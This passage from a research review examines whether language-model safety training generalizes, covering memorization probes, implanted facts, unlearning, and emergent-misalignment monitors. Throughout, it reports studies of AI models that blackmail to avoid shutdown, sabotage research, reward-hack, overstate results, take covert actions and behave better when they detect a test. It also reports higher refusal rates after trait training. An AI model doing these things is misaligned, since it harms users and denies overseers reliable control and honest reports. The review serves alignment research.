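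In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of 0.537. Averaged over layers, the gap was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. These results come from only five to eight texts per model. A larger test on Pythia-70M used 30 texts known to be in its training data, though 28 came from GitHub, a code-sharing site. In that test, the probe's accuracy peaked at 0.965 and the gap at 0.413.

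Part of the signal does not come from memorization. On a set of seven texts, a Pythia-70M network with random weights, which can't have memorized anything, had an average gap of 0.188, about three fifths of the trained model's 0.323. The two differed more in later layers, and by the last layer the random network's gap had disappeared while the trained model's was still 0.241. When Rupa and Andy closely matched the vocabulary of the memorized and control texts, accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73 across the layers. Different memorized texts do seem to share a feature, but it is weaker than the headline gaps suggest.

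That feature is also separate from the mechanism that recites the text. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from the activations at layer 4, the gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited memorized texts. The probability it gave to each token fell by at most about 11 percent when averaged over a memorized text.

Rupa and Andy tried several existing methods for making a model forget a text. Even when the model stopped reciting the text, a probe could usually still distinguish memorized texts from the controls. The result on the pretrained model is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with so few texts, a probe trained on shuffled labels sometimes scores just as well.

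They also found that after their own method of suppressing recall, a new probe got every held-out text wrong in the last layer. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all right, so the information is still there, though an auditor might mistake zero accuracy for complete erasure. The information is gone only when the probe can do no better than chance, even with its answers reversed.

### When measures of memorization disagree

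Even measures of a model's output can lead to opposite conclusions about memorization. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce made-up secrets, each a code of 16 random characters inside a fixed sentence. They then trained it further on data without the secrets and tested whether it had forgotten them. Their measures, which they call probes, use only the model's outputs.

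The first measure was the average loss on the opening 20 tokens, where a rise suggests forgetting. The second was the average loss on the secret code alone, and the third was how often the model produced the whole target text when it always chose the most likely next token. Fan and colleagues describe three cases in which these disagreed:

| Further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret code | Full text produced afterwards |
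|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |
| Finding items on a screen, secrets only partly learned | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% |

In the first case, the model had produced every secret before the further training. The 20-token measure missed some of the forgetting that followed because it didn't cover the end of the code, where the damage was. In the second, the same measure indicated forgetting, but about 99 percent of the change was in the ordinary words before the code. In the third, it indicated stronger memorization of the secrets, although the loss on the full code had risen and the model couldn't produce any of them.

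The changes in loss are tiny, and Fan and colleagues picked these cases from 34 combinations of training data and settings after seeing the results. Two smaller models did not reproduce all three patterns. The cases still show that a verdict can depend on which tokens a measure covers.

In the first case, 58 of 60 secrets still appeared when the researchers drew up to 16 answers for each. *TRAP* (2026) argues more generally that whether a text can be extracted depends on the prompt, how the model chooses its tokens and the number of attempts.

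### Stored samples and narrow rules

These methods could help auditors of safety training check whether a model has stored the test prompts, which would make its score on them misleading. They would work best on prompts that appeared many times in the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites a finding that detectors of memorized text do little better than chance on sequences that appeared only once. These methods could also miss facts that developers implanted through many differently worded documents, since the model can learn the facts without storing any one document.

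The keyword rule is harder still. It doesn't depend on stored requests, so a probe for memorized text could correctly find nothing. Spikiness would be ambiguous, since a single unit that responds to "bomb" could spike on a request the model had never seen.

The result of a curvature test could depend on which data the auditor averaged over. On the training requests, nearly every refusal would use the keyword rule, so the rule's weight directions would be sharp and the rule would look general. On ordinary text, few inputs would use any refusal mechanism, so the keyword rule and a real ability to recognize harm might both lie in flat directions and look memorized.

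## What fine-tuning on facts and narrow tasks leaves inside a model

Developers can implant a false fact in a language model by training it on thousands of differently worded documents that assume the fact. Detectors of stored text can miss this change, so researchers have looked for other ways to measure it. They want to know whether the model only repeats the fact when asked about it, or also uses it in reasoning, defends it and represents it like something it learned in pretraining. The same question applies to safety training, which also tries to change a pretrained model with comparatively little data.

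### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. Prompting puts the false fact in the model's instructions without changing its weights. Mechanistic editing overwrites selected weights to insert one short claim at a time. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

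Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the models used a fact in tasks that didn't mention it. In the cake example, they asked for smart-oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompted and document-trained models usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, but edited models mostly did not.

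They then challenged the models by telling each one that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and having a second model argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued back with details from those documents. Longer reasoning made little difference in a further test on Qwen3-32B.

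The internal test applied a probe, trained on true and false statements of general knowledge, to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. Its results were therefore similar for facts that models gave up under pressure and facts that they defended. An auditor who relied on this probe would have overestimated how firmly the models held the prompted facts.

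A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one they had left out. The results for document training depended on how plausible the false fact was:

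| Kind of false fact | Example | Main model under challenge | Stricter probe on the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly keeps it | Misses all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly keeps it | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly keeps it | Detects it |
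| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives it up | Detects it |

The stricter probe has the opposite weakness. It detected subtle technical errors, even though document-trained models mostly defended facts of this kind. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may represent a fact differently without treating it as false. They found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

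Some changes were deep in one situation and shallow in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified it as false, so a single score for depth would not have predicted both responses.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Document training needs a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

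On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about each fact helped much less. In a separate run with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The model had thus learned a general way of treating tagged facts.

On questions about the consequences of a fact, this model did almost as well as models trained on that one fact, except for events after its training data ended. It abandoned the fact more often than they did when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted it. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers as the model answered. The count for false facts was high in the original model but low in the new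 one, in the same range as in a model trained on the fact in question. The measurement therefore missed the new model's weakness, and a low count is only weak evidence that a model will maintain a fact when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, even in the written reasoning. This raised the belief rate, but the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. They acknowledge that training against one of their own measures makes the results harder to trust. Developers would face the same problem if they trained a model to score well on any marker of generalization.

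Training on one fact at a time also made the models worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, whereas the model with the tag kept most of this ability. Fine-tuning can evidently change how a model handles text unrelated to the new fact.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such changes can reveal what a model was trained on. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions:

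$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average over texts of }\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues found that this average difference often pointed towards the training topic, even on ordinary text. It would have been close to zero there if fine-tuning affected only text about cakes. They inserted the difference into a model's activations and looked at which words the model then predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a scaled-up difference to the activations while the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

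Minder and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty contained implanted false facts. The others had learned to give harmful advice, to hide a word in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats. The researchers gave the readings to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to each fine-tuned model and its original. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the readings did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

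They suspected overfitting, because all the training documents shared a topic. If they all concern cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words a little more likely everywhere. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been reducing it. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models. In the third, it rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced other directions.

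Here the model overfits to something that all the examples have in common, rather than storing individual examples. The keyword rule in the refusal example similarly depends on words that many requests share.

This kind of trace might be a marker of narrow learning. An auditor could compute it without the training data or examples of future failures, but would need a version of the model from before fine-tuning. In the refusal example, a strong trace on recipes and weather reports would suggest that training had pushed the model towards refusing requests in general.

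The main objection is that the trace may only reflect how artificial these training sets were. The trace weakened considerably when Minder and colleagues added one ordinary pretraining text for every ten documents, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Real safety training usually mixes many kinds of request, so its trace might be too weak to read.

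A weak trace would not show whether the training had implanted a fact deeply or failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding ordinary text removed the trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well. In two other small models, the trace faded with much less harm to how well they learned the facts. Slocum and colleagues also used equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages to implant facts deeply. A model can therefore learn a fact deeply under conditions that leave little trace on unrelated text.

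The trace would also be a poor way to tell the keyword rule from a real ability to recognize harm. Two models trained only on refusals might both show a general push towards refusing, even if only one relied on keywords. Mixing ordinary requests into the training data might remove the push from both, while that model still relied on keywords.

### Changes that raw activations hide

Minder and colleagues looked for a shift that was the same across many texts. A sparse autoencoder can pick out more specific changes. This tool rewrites each activation as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers can often describe what a feature responds to. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each copy with the original. These are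 the cosine similarities at the end of training, where 1 means no change in direction:

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
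| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Both measurements can be right. Suppose an activation has two parts, a large one that hardly varies and a small one that carries the meaning. If fine-tuning changes it from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, even though the meaningful part has reversed. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector and switches features on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activation can produce a large change in the features. An auditor who compared only raw activations could conclude that safety training had changed almost nothing.

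Some of the difference in feature similarity may come from the autoencoders Chopra used, which others had trained on the original model. Chopra cites earlier work showing that such autoencoders can describe a fine-tuned model's activations less accurately.

Chopra also concludes that safety training alters earlier layers than other tasks do. For the refusal task, Chopra counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. But Chopra selected unusually disruptive directions of change and took the ten most affected features for each, so the counts represent three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. They also come from a single training run of one small model.

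The evidence that refusal training has a special effect on early layers is weak. The similarities in the table show that refusal training changed the features at layer 7 slightly less than the inference and mathematics tasks did, and that it changed layer 22 far more than layer 7. Only 2 of the 30 disrupted features at layer 7 concerned safety. Chopra did not test whether any of these changes predicted how the refusals would generalize.

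### Narrow training that spreads

Narrow training data can also change a model's behavior far outside the training topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later work produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice.

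Six of Minder and colleagues' 33 models were of this kind, and their activations still showed traces of the narrow topic. An auditor who found a strong trace of financial advice could therefore be wrong to assume that the model would misbehave only when discussing money.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to use activations to detect the spread during training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait $t$, they ran the original model with instructions that expressed the trait and with instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction $d_t$.

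At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t=\left(\bar h_{\text{checkpoint}}-\bar h_{\text{original}}\right)\cdot d_t$$

They then fitted a model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. It learned from four training sets, some harmful and some not. They tested it on three other sets, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6 percent of the answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The AUC was 0.989. The same kind of predictor did worse with other measurements as its input:

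| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the main direction of change | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

When the monitor used seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, it missed 36.9 percent, so the choice of traits mattered. To check that the monitor was not simply detecting fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and the other with safe ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, safe training moved the activations 72 percent as far as dangerous training did. Across the four models, however, those trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.46 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after dangerous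 training. The monitor missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and gave false alarms on 0.9 percent of the safe ones.

This is one of the better results for a marker, since activations on neutral prompts tracked behavior that training loss largely did not reflect. But the monitor mostly detected misalignment as it appeared. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it first warned before the behavior crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. Its main advantage is that it uses fewer resources than testing a model's answers at every checkpoint.

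The monitor also needs examples of the failure it is meant to find. Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice data from a larger calibration set, and the share of missed checkpoints rose only to 7.6 percent. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, the last remaining set that had made all four models misaligned, the share rose to 68 percent.

The monitor also did worse when the model or the training method changed. When all the weights were trained instead of a small added set, it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all of them before it was recalibrated on that model and 16.4 percent afterward. It failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable. An auditor who receives a finished model and doesn't know whether the starting model was safe could face the same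 failure.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and developers usually judge them by how many test questions the model can still answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. It concludes that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

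凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that some of the models scored close to 25 percent on four-option multiple-choice questions, about the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or this test may have failed to reveal it.

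Interventions on the models' internals gave more direct evidence. In several models, resetting a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning moved some of the right answers back to first place. That few neurons are unlikely to contain all the missing facts, so the rest of the model had probably kept much of the knowledge. For two unlearning methods, removing a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

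According to 凤凰网, the methods hid answers in two main ways. In some models, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed near the output. In others, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption of the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked the second way. Good results on new questions about the same subject could therefore come from such a trigger, while the facts remain in the model.

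Tests of outputs alone also suggest that models can retain information they seem to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but different questions and strategic prompts could bring it back. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

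However, recovered test scores can exaggerate how much knowledge remains. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems raised accuracy on the hazardous questions for five of six unlearning methods. For one of the five, accuracy on general questions also rose, so the model may have become more capable overall. On closer reading, only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers seemed genuine, and the rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text.

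Unlearning has failed if the knowledge is still hidden in the model, but refusal training is meant to leave knowledge in place. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a house should still know about locks. An auditor would need to know which requests trigger the refusal. Shone and Dunlap could trace what suppressed the answers partly because they had each model's earlier version and a set of questions it used to answer correctly. An auditor of refusals would need a similar set of harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data.

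## Behavioral tests of whether safety training generalizes

Most of what researchers know about how safety training generalizes comes from testing models in situations the training left out. These tests show that safety training sometimes works in the situations it covered and few others. Researchers can also use the failures found this way to check an internal marker of generalization.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. They found that safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer far more than those of later tokens. Even without safety training, a base model mostly went on to refuse if its answer began with a stock refusal. A model could therefore score perfectly on the 1,000 requests in the refusal example mainly by learning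 how to open its answers. The finding concerns older models, and later safety training has gone well beyond refusals.

### Training on situations that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models. The main tests were three honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

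They first generated scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model turned down the bad option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Although this training data closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15 percent.

Next they changed how the answers were written by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, such as to act openly and respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The model still rejected the bad option every time, but it explained more of its ethical reasoning. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3 percent.

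A third kind of data looked much less like the test. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice about the dilemma. The model has no tools and no decision of its own to make.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned acts on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
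| Similar scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the honeypots, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer in general.

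They point to a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The experimental pair is better evidence because the released models also differ in many other ways.

That pair would be a good test of a marker of generalization. Both models started from Sonnet 4 and fail about 1 percent of the time on the honeypots. An auditor could compute the marker on honeypot transcripts alone and check whether it indicates more generalization in the model trained on advice. With only one pair, the marker could be right by chance, and the two training sets differ in size as well as content.

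It is less clear why the advice worked. The title of the work suggests that the model has to learn the reasons for good behavior, and the drop from 15 to 3 percent supports this, because the actions in the two training sets were equally good. Kim and Kim's refusal experiment also supports it, since the model that learned from reasons without a stock refusal rejected fewer harmless questions. But the advice set's effect depended heavily on the last production step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than no training. Changing the format was therefore not enough, and the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding reasons.

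The honeypots also became a less independent test as the work went on. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of their datasets and comparing the results. If researchers choose training data by how well the resulting models score on a test, the best score partly reflects that selection, even if no model trains on the test itself. The broader assessment is therefore more informative than the 1 percent figure.

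### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

Anthropic has also written a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about it, much as Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, well-constructed set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar tests.

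The researchers acknowledge that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it. It could recite the document perfectly and still act against it.

The researchers infer from a correlation between behavioral scores that the models had not just stored the text. Across many experimental models, those that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often.

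This inference is weak because the models had trained on different amounts of material. If training on more documents improves both recall and behavior, the scores will correlate even if recall has no effect on behavior. A more informative test would compare models with equal recall to find what distinguishes those that behave well from those that don't. In the same work, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores, so recall can evidently improve without values improving.

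The models also answered differently when asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". The gap persisted after further training on good answers, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned about.

The fall in blackmail is better evidence of generalization than the correlation. The constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios, so a model that had only memorized its wording would have had no answer to recall. The documents must have changed something that affects behavior in unfamiliar situations, which could be an understanding of the principles or a more general expectation that AIs in stories behave well. The results don't distinguish between these two, which might fail in different situations.

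### Good behavior in chat and bad behavior with tools

A model can also learn to behave well in one kind of situation and keep misbehaving in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They gave a model information about such exploits and then trained it on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. (This is a form of emergent misalignment.)

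They then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. An auditor who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training worked. Later replications found less misalignment, so the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the training setup. Still, even one such model shows that good behavior in chat does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

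Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures of the Claude 4 models to a similar gap. Nearly all the safety training for those models consisted of chat without tools. They suggest that in situations outside the safety training, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behavior, or whether the bad behavior had spread from training on other skills. Further reinforcement learning made their experimental models more aligned, which counts against both explanations.

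In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference to whether sabotage is wrong, so the model's good behavior must have depended partly on the name Claude, much as the keyword rule depends on "bomb". That name was nearly always present in training.

The researchers also added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to the prompts in their chat-style safety training. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but honeypot scores improved faster during training, by a small but statistically significant amount. This suggests that some of the earlier failure came from superficial differences between chat and agentic tasks.

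### Anti-scheming training

For deception, a good test score is harder to interpret because a model might behave well only when it notices the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against covert or deceptive actions. "Scheming" means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Training used a narrow set of situations, and the 26 tests covered many others, including sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance.

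| Model | Covert actions, before → after | Mentions being tested, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions fell sharply, even in situations well outside those used in training. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. In further experiments with o3, Apollo Research found that reasoning about being tested causes the model to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models recognizing tests better, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

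The table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be explained by the models' stated awareness of being tested. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 percent of samples. If both columns cover the same samples, stated awareness could explain at most 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point fall, even if every sample that mentioned testing would otherwise have contained a covert action. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. Awareness that the models did not write down could explain more, and the written reasoning can't rule that out.

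The anti-scheming training was probably not the only cause of the extra awareness. In a separate reinforcement learning run for general abilities, with no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent.

The researchers also tried anti-scheming training on a model they knew to be misaligned. They first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which also made it more likely to take covert actions unrelated to that goal. Anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the sabotage, but closer testing still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue the goal. In o4-mini without the hidden goal, later training on other skills raised covert actions slightly, from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, and the model began to treat the rules a little more like suggestions.

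### How much awareness of a test changes behavior

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how OpenAI agents decide what to do when they run into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable cases from real use, although one might expect models to behave better in tests.

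The gap may exist because the models misjudged the test's purpose. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the score. However, telling an agent what a safety test measures more or less tells it what to do, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would work out the purpose and adjust their behavior by themselves.

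A much vaguer hint changed the behavior of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. The experiment added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

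Without any such line, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10 percent of the time across a wider set of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaws. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the real change is in how it treats recognizable temptations. If so, the model would have learned the kind of narrow rule an auditor fears, but one ordinary task is little evidence for this.

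The effect of evaluation awareness differs too much between these models for a general correction, so an auditor has to measure it on each one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that this measurement is missing for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged, partly from internal measurements, that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result.

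### Training on broad traits

The most extensive positive result comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that tested them in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning, and the model was rewarded for showing the traits in them. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data only.

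The trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests that others had built for other purposes. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Results improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and worsened by a statistically significant amount on 3.

A broad training set may overlap with a broad set of tests, so the researchers also ran a narrower experiment that limited the trait training to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a gain that a rule about medical advice could not have produced.

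The improvement depended on rewarding the traits. Trait rewards improved results on seven of the ten tests the researchers checked. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten results improved significantly.

Some of the gain came with more refusals, which can raise a safety score without better judgment. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

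Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed evaluation awareness by looking separately at 16 tests built from real user conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of these, so the improvement was not confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on the 16 tests was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the trained model may have become better at recognizing when it is being tested. They acknowledge that they can't exclude the second explanation.

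The trained model's scores also fell less when it was prompted or fine-tuned to behave badly. When a prompt told it to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell by 0.12, while the comparison model's fell by 0.25. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. This second comparison doesn't show that the traits caused the smaller drop, because a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

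Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few shared traits, which would explain why training in one field helps in others. Their survey of OpenAI models gives this only modest support. Across models, scores on different alignment tests were more positively correlated than chance would produce, but the average rank correlation was only 0.11, so a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. A composite score for the traits had a higher average correlation, 0.25, and a correlation of 0.84 with one test of deception.

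Both these results and Anthropic's indicate that safety training can extend far beyond its training situations. In both, the more successful data covered varied situations that called for judgment. In Anthropic's work, models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage after later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. A safety-trained model may therefore have learned more than a narrow rule, but it is difficult to tell how far a particular model's training extends.

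### What developers can learn from behavior

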